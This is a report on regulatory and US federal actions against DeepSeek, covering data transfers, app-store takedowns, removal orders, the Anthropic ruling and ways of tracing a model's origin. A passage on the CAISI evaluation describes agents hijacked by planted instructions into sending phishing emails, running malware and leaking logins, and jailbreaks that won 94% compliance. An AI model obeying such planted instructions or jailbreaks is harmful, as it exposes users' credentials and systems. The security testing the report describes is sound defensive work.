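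The PIPC reported on 24 April that DeepSeek had sent users' personal data to companies in China and the United States without obtaining consent or disclosing the transfers in its privacy policy. One recipient, a cloud platform called Volcano owned by TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, received the text of users' prompts as well as details of their devices, networks and apps. DeepSeek said it used Volcano to fix security weaknesses and improve the interface, but the PIPC considered sending the prompts unnecessary. DeepSeek told the regulator that it had blocked further transfers of prompts from 10 April, according to a news report reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Asia Business Daily gives the date as 10 March.

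The privacy policy was available only in Chinese and English, and it did not name the person responsible for protecting data or explain how DeepSeek would destroy it. Users had no way to keep their prompts out of the training data. DeepSeek's terms excluded children under 14, but the company did not check new users' ages.

The policy also listed users' keystroke rhythms among the data collected, and Oregon had cited this when it blocked the app on state devices. DeepSeek told the PIPC that it had written the list before deciding what to collect, and that it had never gathered keystroke data. If that is true, some of the early alarm came from a carelessly written privacy policy.

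DeepSeek corrected several faults during the inspection. On 17 March it let users opt out of training, on 28 March it submitted a Korean-language privacy policy, and it also introduced an age check. The PIPC then issued "correction recommendations" for the clear breaches. DeepSeek had to establish a legal basis for sending data abroad, immediately destroy the prompts it had already sent to Volcano, and keep its Korean privacy policy public. The PIPC also recommended improvements where a breach was less certain, such as better security across DeepSeek's systems.

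A company may refuse such recommendations, but if it accepts them within ten days, they count as an official order (Radio Free Asia, *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas*, 2025). It must then report to the PIPC on what it has done, in this case within 60 days.

The app returned to both stores on 28 April, ten weeks after the suspension began. DeepSeek now named four overseas recipients of Korean users' data, three in China and one in the United States, and told users that they could refuse the transfer, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*. The PIPC had obtained these changes and an end to the transfer of prompts to Volcano, but other data still went to China. When the app returned, an official could not yet confirm that Volcano's copies of the old prompts had been deleted.

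The PIPC planned at least two follow-up checks. *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's database of digital regulation, records a further finding on 27 November 2025 that covered the voluntary suspension and the corrective measures.

### Berlin

DeepSeek told the Garante, Italy's data-protection authority, that it had no interest in the Italian market, but it kept its app in the German app stores, with a description in German. On 6 May 2025, Meike Kamp, Berlin's data-protection commissioner, told DeepSeek to withdraw the app from those stores, stop sending personal data to China, or meet the GDPR's conditions for sending data there. DeepSeek did none of these, and on 27 June Kamp announced that she had reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content (Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection, 2025).

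Under the GDPR, a company may transfer personal data to a country outside the EU if the EU has formally recognised that country's data protection as adequate. Otherwise, the company must normally provide safeguards, such as contracts that give users enforceable rights. The EU has not recognised China's protection as adequate. Kamp found that DeepSeek had not given convincing evidence of equivalent protection there, since Chinese authorities have extensive access to data that companies hold and users have no effective legal remedy. She concluded that the transfers breached Article 46(1).

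Christakis and Raj doubt that this was the right article. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the EU's data-protection authorities, says in its guidelines that a transfer occurs only when one organisation passes data to another. If a foreign company collects data directly from users in the EU, the GDPR's transfer rules do not apply to that collection, although the rest of the GDPR does. On this view, the Garante was more precise in treating storage in China as a security failure under Article 32.

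The commissioner's announcement suggests a possible reply, since it describes transfers to "Chinese data processors". If these are separate companies from DeepSeek, passing data on to them could count as a transfer even though collecting it from users did not. The dispute is over which provision DeepSeek broke, and neither side argues that it was free to ignore the GDPR.

Kamp turned to the app stores because DeepSeek had no office in the EU, while Apple and Google run their European stores through companies in Ireland. She used Article 16 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, which lets anyone notify a platform of content they consider illegal. The platform must review the notice promptly but makes its own decision. Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* objects that this makes Apple and Google decide complicated privacy disputes, and that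 the same app could be illegal in one EU country and acceptable in another.

In August the app was still available. Pulse-Z's *Berlin pushes back* reported that Google did not intend to remove it and that Apple had not replied. The annual report by Kamp, the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (*Jahresbericht der Berliner Beauftragten für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit zum 31. Dezember 2025*), records that both companies eventually refused to remove it. She planned to file a complaint under Article 20 of the DSA, which would oblige the two companies to reconsider. If that failed, she could take the case to a dispute-settlement body under Article 21, which cannot impose a binding decision. At last report, in late January 2026, people in Germany could still download DeepSeek from both stores.

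### The same prompt, sent to two companies

The three authorities were dealing with a company that receives people's data. When someone else runs the weights, that person or company becomes legally responsible for the data instead.

Suppose a woman in Milan uses DeepSeek's website to write a letter to her landlord, explaining that she fell behind on the rent after an operation. Her prompt contains personal data, including information about her health and the landlord's name. The prompt travels with details of her device and network to DeepSeek's servers in China, where the model generates the letter. DeepSeek stores the prompt and decides how long to keep it and whether to train on it, which makes DeepSeek the controller. If she wants the prompt erased, she has to ask DeepSeek. If DeepSeek ignores her, the Garante can take action, but only against a company in China. The Garante's order already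 forbids DeepSeek to process the prompt.

A company in Turin could instead download R1 and run it on a rented server in Italy, with its own chat page. If the woman typed the same words there, they would go only to that server, not to DeepSeek. The letter it produced would probably be very similar.

The Turin company decides whether to log the conversation, who may read it and when to delete it, so it is the controller. It must tell the woman what it does with her data, have a legal basis for processing it and keep it secure. The business that rents out the server and acts on the company's instructions is a processor, which has narrower duties. If something goes wrong, the Garante can inspect or fine the Turin company because it is in Italy. The Garante's order against DeepSeek does not cover the Turin company, which is free to offer R1 as long as it obeys the GDPR.

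DeepSeek designed R1, but it would not share responsibility for the woman's prompt by the reasoning Kamp's office applied to an electronic filing system for Berlin's agencies. According to the Berlin commissioner's annual report, the Senate Chancellery, the office of the city's head of government, designed and operated that system, provided the user accounts and set general security measures. The agencies decided what personal data to put into it. Kamp's office concluded that the Chancellery and the agencies should be jointly responsible, with the city's IT centre as a processor. DeepSeek, by contrast, does not operate the Turin company's service or manage its accounts. It would still have to answer for any personal data it used to train the model.

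The woman cannot tell from the chat page whether the Turin company is running its own copy of the model or has connected the page to DeepSeek's API. If it uses the API, her prompt goes to China. The company must then account for sending it there, and the Garante's order bars DeepSeek from processing it. AGCM dealt with a similar problem in the case of NOVA AI, an app that gives users access to several companies' chatbots. The operator had to make clear that it only provides the interface, and to describe each chatbot.

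If a user ran one of the small distilled DeepSeek models on her own laptop instead of using the app, the GDPR would not apply, because it exempts purely personal or household activity.

### Why South Korea obtained more

South Korea's regulator, the PIPC, secured most of the changes it wanted within three months, whereas Italy's order was still in force a year later and Berlin's request had failed. Christakis and Raj suggest three reasons. The PIPC had a reputation for tough enforcement and, as IAPP reports, had once ordered a company to destroy an AI model trained on unlawfully obtained data. South Korea's law on local representatives makes it easier to hold foreign companies to account. And DeepSeek may have valued the South Korean market more than any single European market.

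The last explanation has the most direct support. In March 2025 the PIPC's chair, Ko Hak-soo, said that DeepSeek "considers the Korean market important" and had promised to try to comply, according to Asia Business Daily's *Goh Hak-su, Head of the KBO Committee* (2025). Two months earlier, DeepSeek had told the Garante that it had never planned to enter the Italian market. A company has more reason to accept a regulator's conditions if it wants its service back.

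An earlier Italian case supports this. In March 2023 the Garante temporarily banned ChatGPT, also for breaching the GDPR. OpenAI wanted to return, so it improved its privacy notices and let users opt out of training, and the Garante lifted the ban within weeks. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI was far better equipped to deal with regulators. DeepSeek reportedly had fewer than 200 employees when R1 came out, and it faced inquiries from a dozen countries at once.

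DeepSeek made some concessions in Europe. On 14 February 2025, it added a section for European users to its privacy policy, which listed their rights and acknowledged that their data was stored in China. In May, it chose a firm in Vienna as its EU representative, a week after the Greek authority ordered it to appoint one. But as of January 2026, it had not given European users the clear opt-out from training that it had introduced in South Korea.

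The PIPC could bargain over the app because DeepSeek needed the app stores to reach new users and could change the service for all users at once. The PIPC had no such leverage over copies of the weights already stored in South Korea, because their owners needed nothing more from DeepSeek.

The PIPC did not try to restrict those copies. While new downloads of the app were still suspended, Ko said using open-source models was "something to be encouraged", provided the authorities watched for security problems. In Italy, the Garante's order prohibited DeepSeek's own data processing but left people free to download R1, run it privately or offer it to others in compliance with the GDPR. It also placed no duty on individuals who opened DeepSeek's website. In Germany, Kamp's notices did not require anyone to stop using the app and did not concern the weights.

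On 3 February 2025, Luxembourg's data-protection authority advised against installing DeepSeek's model and configuration files in IT systems, and warned users never to enter personal or confidential data in the online service. People in Luxembourg could lawfully ignore this advice. The authority's main concern, that DeepSeek might record and analyse users' prompts without adequate safeguards, applies to the online service but not to the files.

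## US federal statutes and removal orders, December 2025 to October 2026

Through most of 2025, each US federal agency decided whether its staff could use DeepSeek. Agencies set these rules in memos, which they could withdraw as easily as they had issued them, and the memos differed on whether they covered downloaded weights. Congress passed the first binding rules in December 2025, for the military and the intelligence agencies. In 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) banned DeepSeek from the civilian agencies, and the officials responsible for defence and intelligence systems issued their own orders. These rules govern only federal systems and contracts. Private businesses and individuals in the United States may still use DeepSeek (The Korea Times, *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*, 2026).

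### Two bills that stalled

Josh Gottheimer introduced the *No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act* (US Congress, 2025) in the House on 7 February 2025, with 17 co-sponsors from both parties. The bill would have given the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that supervises federal agencies, 60 days to write standards requiring agencies to remove every "covered application". It defines this as the DeepSeek application or "any successor application or service" from High Flyer, the hedge fund that owns DeepSeek, or from a company High Flyer owns. Gottheimer later urged state governors to ban the DeepSeek app.

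The bill also covered any "successor" app, so DeepSeek could not have escaped the ban by releasing the app under a new name. But much like Florida's directive, the bill did not clearly cover weights on an agency's own server. It exempted law enforcement, national security work and security researchers, as long as agencies documented how they would limit the risk. The House sent the bill to committee the day Gottheimer introduced it, and CongressDocket's tracking page, *No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act* (2025), shows no action since.

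US Senators Rick Scott and Gary Peters introduced a broader bill, the *No Adversarial AI Act*, on 25 June 2025. Under the bill, the Federal Acquisition Security Council, an inter-agency body that assesses risks in the technology the government buys, would have compiled a public list of AI "produced or developed by a foreign adversary". The adversaries were China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A company counted as an adversary entity if it was headquartered in one of these countries or if owners from them held at least 20% of it. The owner of a listed model could have it removed by certifying, with evidence, that no foreign adversary had developed it.

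The bill would have given agency heads 90 days to "review and consider" the listed AI for exclusion and removal, but it would not itself have banned anything. Agencies could have kept using a listed model for "scientifically valid research", testing, counterterrorism or counterintelligence, or to protect mission-critical work, if their heads gave written notice to Congress and the Office of Management and Budget. PolicySoup's *No Adversarial AI Act* (2025) lists the House version as still in committee. Several parts of the two bills, including the word "successor", the 20% threshold and the research exception, reappeared in the defence law that Congress passed that December.

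### What Congress enacted

Congress sets military policy each year in the National Defense Authorization Act. The Act for fiscal 2026 became law on 18 December 2025, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. Section 1532 bans DeepSeek from the Department of Defense, and section 6604 bans it from the intelligence agencies' national security systems.

Section 1532 gave the Secretary of Defense 30 days, until 17 January 2026, to require the removal of "covered artificial intelligence" from the department's systems and devices. *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, in the AGORA archive of AI legislation, defines this as "any artificial intelligence, or successor artificial intelligence" developed by DeepSeek or High Flyer. The definition also covers AI from any entity that High Flyer owns, funds or supports, or in which it directly or indirectly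 holds at least 20%. The ban would therefore cover an American start-up's models if High Flyer bought 20% of the company.

Congress wrote the definition to cover more than applications and services, so an engineer at an air base who downloads R1 and runs it on a disconnected computer is using covered AI.

The section does not define "successor artificial intelligence". The phrase covers at least the models DeepSeek has released since R1. It is less clear whether it covers a model that another company makes by training R1's weights further, because the successor must be "developed by" DeepSeek or a company connected to High Flyer. In *AI Supply Chain and Security*, the law firm Freshfields expects complex questions about what the phrase covers.

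Section 1532 of the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act requires the Pentagon to remove only AI developed by DeepSeek and the High Flyer group. For other developers in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, or on certain US government lists, the Secretary had to "consider issuing" guidance within 30 days but could decide against it. The statute alone therefore does not ban Alibaba's Qwen models from the Pentagon. Some summaries describe a broader ban, including the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, which describes the section as prohibiting the Pentagon from using AI systems from those four countries in general.

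Contractors may not use covered AI "with respect to the performance of a contract" with the department. A company that makes radar parts could still use DeepSeek in its marketing office. Freshfields expects the department to make suppliers certify compliance. A supplier that certifies falsely could be sued under the False Claims Act, which penalises companies that deceive the government to get paid.

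The Secretary can waive the ban case by case for scientifically valid research, for testing and analysis needed for national security, for operations such as counterterrorism, and for mission-critical functions. Each waiver must come with the steps the Secretary considers necessary to reduce the risk.

Section 6604 is narrower. According to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*, it covers "the DeepSeek application or any successor application or service". This wording is almost the same as in Gottheimer's bill but leaves out High Flyer. The Director of National Intelligence had 60 days, until 16 February 2026, to write standards for removing the application and its successors from national security systems that an intelligence agency or its contractor operates. The standards had to include exceptions for "national security purposes and research activities",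 with rules for limiting the risk in each case.

In the same Act, Congress banned DeepSeek's AI from the military but banned only its application and services from intelligence systems. Congress may have intended the difference, but it could equally have come from copying an earlier bill about phones and laptops. Neither section applied to the Treasury, the State Department or the other civilian agencies.

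### Exclusion and Removal Order 2026-01

For those agencies, DHS used an older law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). The Act grew out of a 2017 directive that barred agencies from using products made by Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company. Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion And Removal Order Against Acronis AG* (2025) describes the procedure.

The Federal Acquisition Security Council investigates a supplier, recommends an order, and gives the supplier 30 days to respond. The recommendation goes to the Secretary of Homeland Security for civilian agencies, the Secretary of Defense for defence systems, and the Director of National Intelligence for intelligence systems. Each can adopt, change or reject it. An exclusion order stops agencies from buying a product, and a removal order requires them to remove it from their systems. The supplier can appeal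 to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of receiving notice.

The government first used this power in September 2025, when the Director of National Intelligence banned Acronis, a Swiss company that sells cybersecurity and data-protection software, from intelligence systems. Within three days, the General Services Administration, which runs a central online store for federal buyers, announced that it had removed Acronis products from the store.

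Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin signed Exclusion and Removal Order 2026-01 against DeepSeek. DHS announced it in a notice published on 20 October 2026 in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, under docket DHS-2026-0628. The copy of the order attached to the notice lists a release date of 24 July, according to The Vanguard USA's *DHS orders civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek AI products* (2026). CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* instead dated the order 26 June, and Cybernews' *US bans DeepSeek AI products from federal agencies* (2026) dated it 26 July.

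The order's removal requirement is broader than its exclusion requirement. The exclusion applies to "DeepSeek, DeepSeek-affiliated entities, and their products", which agencies must keep off approved-product lists and out of online marketplaces. The removal also applies to "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". Both quotations are from *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026), an article by the law firm Wiley in The Legal 500. Read literally, this wording would let an agency buy another company's DeepSeek-based tool but require the agency to remove it at once. Agencies would have no good reason to do this, and the Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems*, describes the purchasing ban as covering such tools too.

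Both parts took effect on 24 July. The order covers civilian agencies in the executive branch but excludes their national security systems and the networks that hold their most restricted intelligence. It names no other Chinese developer, so it does not cover Moonshot AI's Kimi models or Alibaba's Qwen models.

An agency that cannot comply can ask for an exemption, a waiver of particular requirements, or more time. According to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026), its written request must identify the product, give a reason such as harm to mission-critical work, and describe other steps to reduce the risk. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, answers each request in writing. The order appears to have no standing exception for research, so a civilian laboratory that wanted to study DeepSeek's models, as two Energy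 Department laboratories did in 2025, would have to apply like any other office.

Agencies had to request exceptions by 22 September, 60 days after the order was issued. The Federal Register published the notice four weeks after that deadline. The agencies had the July memo and could apply in time, but a supplier that first heard of the order in October was too late to ask its customer to seek an exception.

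The Secretary must review the order within a year and annually after that. Until agencies finish removing DeepSeek, DHS encourages them to monitor traffic in and out of their networks, keep fuller logs and flag unusual activity. MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products* reports that a team at CISA oversees the work.

### What contractors must do

A removal order binds a private company only if it is a contractor or subcontractor to a federal agency, according to the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. A standard contract clause requires the company to make a "reasonable inquiry" into whether it or any subcontractor has supplied a banned product to the government or used one in carrying out the contract. If it finds one, it must report to the agency within three business days. Within a further 10 business days, it must describe what it has done to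 limit the damage and prevent a recurrence, according to Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025).

Suppose a company that runs a benefits hotline for a civilian agency reads about the order on Tuesday 20 October. It questions its subcontractors and learns on Thursday 22 October that one of them translates callers' letters with a DeepSeek model. The company must report this by Tuesday 27 October and send the second report within 10 business days of the first. If the subcontractor uses the same model for a private hospital's letters, the order doesn't apply to that work.

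The three-day period starts when the company identifies the product. The company must also make a reasonable inquiry, so it cannot avoid the deadline by never looking, but the duty does not require certainty. A subcontractor that bought its translation tool from someone else may honestly not know which model the tool uses, and identifying a hidden base model is itself a technical problem.

### One tool under three orders

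The Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) and the Director of National Intelligence each issued their own order against DeepSeek. Both orders appear in full in a spreadsheet of FASCSA orders on SAM.gov, the government's contracting website, and neither gives reasons. According to Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026), the civilian order is the broadest of the three because it covers products developed using DeepSeek implementations.

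A hypothetical contractor sells a tool for summarising case files. The contractor downloaded R1, trained the weights further on sample files, and runs the resulting model on servers in Virginia with no outside connection, so the tool sends nothing to China. DeepSeek doesn't know the tool exists.

| Rule | Where it applies | What it covers | The contractor's tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| DHS order, July 2026 | Civilian agencies | DeepSeek's products; for removal, also third-party products "developed using DeepSeek implementations" | Banned |
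| Department of War order | Defence systems | Products and services of DeepSeek and its affiliates | Unclear from the order |
| Section 1532, December 2025 | Defence systems and contract work | "any artificial intelligence, or successor artificial intelligence" from DeepSeek or the High Flyer group | Probably banned |
| Director of National Intelligence's order | Intelligence systems | Products and services of DeepSeek and its affiliates | Unclear |
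| Section 6604, December 2025 | Intelligence agencies' national security systems | The DeepSeek application and any "successor application or service" | Probably outside the wording |

A civilian agency must remove the tool, because the contractor made it by changing DeepSeek's weights, and any reasonable meaning of "developed using" includes that. Tamindir's *DeepSeek, ABD Devlet Kurumlarında Yasaklandı* (2026) reports that the trade publication The Register and Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, both read the order as covering DeepSeek models on American servers. Moussouris considers this excessive, because hosting a model in the United States removes most of the risks that come from servers in China.

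For a military customer, whether the Department of War's order applies depends on whether the contractor's model is still DeepSeek's product. Mayer Brown (2026) explains that a ban under FASCSA can extend to software with other information technology embedded in it. If the contractor had left R1's weights unchanged, the government could therefore argue that the tool contained a DeepSeek product. Further training weakens that argument, because the contractor produced the final weights and sells them under its own name. This may not matter in practice, because section 1532 also applies. Most of the fine-tuned model's capabilities come from R1, which is "artificial intelligence" that DeepSeek developed.

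No such statute supports an intelligence agency's order. Section 6604 covers the DeepSeek application and its successors, and a case-file tool from a Virginia contractor is neither in ordinary language. The networks that hold the most sensitive information may therefore have the weakest rule against a self-hosted DeepSeek model. The agencies' security officers can still refuse the tool, and probably would.

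### "Developed using DeepSeek implementations"

The case-file tool is easy to classify under the civilian order because it runs on weights that came from DeepSeek. A product without those weights is harder to classify.

DeepSeek trained and released DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, so the order plainly covers it as a DeepSeek product, even though it started from Meta's weights. An American start-up could instead download a Llama model and train it on Bespoke-Stratos-17k, a public collection of worked solutions generated by R1. The start-up would never have run a DeepSeek model, and its product would contain no DeepSeek weights. But someone ran R1 to write the solutions, and the start-up used them to develop its product, so the phrase, taken literally, covers the start-up's model. It would also cover another model trained on that model's outputs, and so on, because it sets no limit on the length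 of the chain.

Section 1532 is less likely to cover the start-up's model. The start-up developed it, and High Flyer has no stake in the company, so the government would have to argue that a model trained on R1's outputs is a "successor" that DeepSeek developed.

ITPro's *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* summarises the ban as covering any technology built with the aid of DeepSeek's models. That would include a payroll program licensed by a federal agency if a programmer had asked DeepSeek's chatbot for a 40-line function to sort records, checked it, and pasted it in. The finished program would contain no AI model and send nothing to DeepSeek, and an inspector could read every line. According to Tamindir, The Register found it unclear whether the phrase means products that reach DeepSeek through its API or every program written with its help.

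A narrower reading fits the order's purpose better. Under it, an "implementation" of a model would be a running copy, and a product would be "developed using" a model if it contains the model or sends requests to it. The ban would then cover the case-file tool and any program that calls DeepSeek's API, but not the start-up's distilled model or the payroll program. DHS advises agencies to monitor network traffic while they remove DeepSeek, which makes sense for products that run a DeepSeek model but not for a sorting function that someone wrote with one.

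Contractors may still choose the broad reading, because reporting a harmless product is less risky for them than failing to report a banned one. But the broad reading is nearly impossible to enforce, because code written with a chatbot's help carries no reliable mark of which chatbot was used, and the programmer may not remember. Gabrielle Hempel, a security strategist at Exabeam, told ITPro that the challenge would be to make such requirements "sufficiently clear and technically enforceable".

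Even on the narrow reading, an agency may not know it has anything to remove. Gateways such as OpenRouter pass a customer's requests to many companies' models through a single connection, so an agency's software could be sending some requests to a DeepSeek model without anyone having chosen it.

### Where the stated risks lie

Most of DHS's reasons for the order concern the hosted service. Like Oregon's memo of February 2025, the order cites the data that DeepSeek collects from users and stores on servers in China, and it adds that analysts could combine this data with public information to produce "actionable intelligence". The notice, as quoted by ITPro, links the collection of account data to "DeepSeek-hosted instances of their models", which excludes a copy on an agency's own server.

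As another reason, the order cites a February 2025 report in which the security company NowSecure found multiple critical vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's iPhone app. Deleting the app removes those flaws from a phone.

The order also states that "the models themselves may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". The next sentence, as quoted in TechRadar's *DeepSeek AI tools banned from US government agency systems*, begins with "Indeed" and cites the flaws in the iPhone app. Software that accompanies the weights could contain malicious code, and a developer could in principle train a model to misbehave in particular circumstances, but the app's flaws are not evidence of either, because the app is a separate program. MeriTalk reports that the signed order gives another reason, that DeepSeek's models could generate inaccurate, biased or harmful content. That problem can persist when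 an agency runs the weights itself.

Better evidence about the weights comes from an evaluation published in September 2025 by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's standards institute, NIST. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, an updated version called R1-0528, and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. CAISI ran the DeepSeek models on its own servers from downloaded weights, so its results describe the files that anyone can obtain.

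CAISI set the models up as agents, programs that carry out tasks such as handling email, and tested whether malicious instructions planted in the material they read could hijack them. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as those built on the leading US models to follow the planted instructions instead of the user's. In the simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and gave away users' login details. CAISI also made openly malicious requests using a common jailbreaking technique, wording meant to get around a model's training to refuse. R1-0528 complied with 94% of these requests, compared with 8% for the US models.

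The contractor's case-file tool would have these weaknesses too, unless the further training had happened to correct them. Without an outside connection, a hijacked model could not send passwords to an attacker, but it could still write a false summary if someone had hidden an instruction in a case file. CAISI's results give an agency a reason to be careful with self-hosted DeepSeek models, although they don't show deliberate sabotage by DeepSeek. A model from any other country with the same weaknesses would deserve the same care. The models CAISI tested were about a year old or more when Mullin signed the order. The order applies to everything DeepSeek makes, so it covers V4.1-Flash-1017, which the company released only days before the notice appeared, regardless of that model's security.

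China objected to the order in general terms. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, told Reuters that China opposes the over-extension of national security and "the politicization of science, technology and trade issues", according to TechRadar. The objection is weak for the hosted service, since most governments would hesitate to let officials send documents to servers under a rival's jurisdiction. It is stronger against the ban on self-hosted copies, for which DHS offered little evidence of its own.

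### The Anthropic ruling

A month before the notice appeared, an appeals court had interpreted "supply-chain risk" broadly in a case about an American company. In March 2026 the Department of War designated Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, a supply-chain risk after it refused a contract term about how the department could use its technology. Anthropic was the first American company to receive such a designation. The department relied on section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, which applies only to defence purchases, and section 4713 of title 41, the part of FASCSA that lets an agency act without an order based on a recommendation from the Council.

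Anthropic challenged the department's use of both section 3252 and section 4713. On 27 August a federal court in California ruled against the department's use of section 3252, which defines the risk in terms of what an "adversary" might do. On 25 September the appeals court in Washington, in a divided decision, upheld the designation under section 4713, which refers to the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, extract data from it, add unwanted functions or otherwise manipulate it. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority held that the supplier need not have hostile intent. It also found that the department had skipped procedures the Act requires before a designation, but treated this as harmless error.

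The designation had already caused confusion among defence contractors. Mondaq's *DoW's Anthropic Ban Goes Live* (2026) reports that offices in the same agency sent suppliers different certification forms, with different deadlines and definitions, while some large contractors wrote their own versions for subcontractors. The DeepSeek orders, which have three different scopes, could similarly confuse a company that sells one product to civilian, military and intelligence customers.

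The majority accepted that the way Anthropic had trained Claude could constrain military operations even if the company could not reach the model after delivery. This is the part of the ruling most relevant to self-hosted DeepSeek models, because it implies that a model's weights alone can make it a supply-chain risk. The ruling did not concern DeepSeek, and the orders against DeepSeek came through the Council under other sections. However, the Department of Energy's *RFO Part 40 & 52 Model Text* (2025) shows that the rewritten federal purchasing rules take their definition of supply-chain risk from section 4713. A contractor who argued in court that its offline DeepSeek model poses no such risk because it sends nothing to China would probably have to overcome the majority's reasoning.

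## Finding a banned model inside another product, 2026

A court can hear an argument about an offline DeepSeek model only if someone has identified the model as DeepSeek's. The removal order that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) issued in July 2026 also covers other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations", so whether it bans a product depends on how the product was developed. Buyers can seldom tell, because they see only a chat window or a button in a program, under a brand name the seller chose.

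In a report of 20 November, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) wrote that a model "can be downloaded once, adapted, renamed, and passed into other products". They considered Chinese models much harder to trace than Huawei's network equipment, which Congress paid $5 billion to replace. An inspector can find a radio by visiting its tower, but there is no equivalent place to look for a model built into another product.

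### How four companies' models became known

The committees opened their inquiry on 29 April with letters to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. They asked which Chinese models the companies used, why they had chosen them and what contact they had with the developers (Jones, 2026, *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*). In July the committees added the delivery company DoorDash to the inquiry. No federal order prohibited private companies from using these models, but the cases show how outsiders learned of their use.

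Anysphere released Composer 2, Cursor's main in-house model, in March 2026. It had built the model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the committees cite Anysphere's own technical report for this, but add that it became public "only after an independent developer identified the underlying model".

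If a government had already banned Kimi on the same terms as DHS's ban on DeepSeek, a federal contractor whose programmers used Composer 2 on its release day would have been using a banned product, with no ordinary way to find out. Cursor has since told the committees that it will "explore phasing out" Chinese models because of geopolitical risk, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*.

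Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, published a model named Rakuten AI 3.0. People who read the configuration files published with the model found that it was built on DeepSeek V3, which DeepSeek had also used to make R1.

Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, had said publicly that the company relied on Alibaba's Qwen models because they were "fast and cheap", and the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) quoted the remark in their letter to him. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on the servers of a US-based provider, and guests who use an assistant built on them have no reason to think it involves Alibaba. The inquiry revealed that this assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day, and that another model summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day, as Bot Mutiny reports.

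DoorDash gave the most detailed account. Its engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers. It had authorised and deployed 25 Chinese model families in a "non-trivial" way, meaning each had cost at least $5,000 in computing and serving. DoorDash could move most uses to another model almost immediately, but replacing a model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months. A company that discovers a banned model late may therefore need months to comply.

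Bot Mutiny reports that Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers nothing and had no continuing contract with any of them. Because the weights were free, an investigator who searched the companies' accounts for payments to Alibaba or Moonshot would have found none. Uren (2026) points out in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* that this use is also missing from data collected by services that route requests to different models.

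Three of these cases became known through a chief executive's remark, the company's answers to Congress and a set of readable files. An outside developer exposed the fourth. Most agencies cannot count on such help for every product they buy, so they need methods that work on unfamiliar products.

### What an investigator needs

The methods differ mainly in the access they require. The table shows how they apply to a model whose files anyone can download and to one that customers can reach only through its maker's product.

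| Method | Access needed | Rakuten AI 3.0 (published files) | Composer 2 (proprietary) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading configuration and tokeniser files | The small files that accompany the weights | Open to anyone | Needs Anysphere's cooperation |
| Comparing weights | The full weights of both models | Open to anyone with enough storage | Needs Anysphere's cooperation |
| Statistical test on outputs | Many prompts to both models | Open to anyone who can run the model | Possible if Cursor passes the prompts on largely unchanged |
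| Asking the model what it is | One conversation | Possible | Possible |

An agency can require a supplier by contract to provide the files, but a member of the public, or a company two steps down the supply chain, usually has only the product.

### Configuration and tokeniser files

A program can't run a model without information about how to arrange its weights, so developers publish a short configuration file that the program reads first. The file gives the name of the model's design, the number of layers, the width of each layer and the size of the vocabulary. A reader can check it within a minute. If a Japanese company's file gives a DeepSeek design and the same dimensions as DeepSeek V3, the reader has good reason to suspect that the company's model is based on V3.

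Finding the name of a DeepSeek design in a model's file is a lead, but it doesn't prove that the model contains DeepSeek's weights. DeepSeek has described its designs publicly, and another developer can adopt one, fill it with random numbers and train it from scratch. The resulting model would have DeepSeek's architecture but none of its weights. A developer can also hide a DeepSeek model's origin by renaming the design in the file and supplying matching software to load it.

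The tokeniser is harder to disguise. It cuts text into tokens and gives each one a number from a fixed list, which can have more than 100,000 entries. Two developers working separately would almost never produce the same list in the same order. A developer who builds on someone else's weights normally keeps the list, because the model was trained with that numbering and would need retraining to use another. But anyone can reuse a published tokeniser for a new model, so a match is not proof either.

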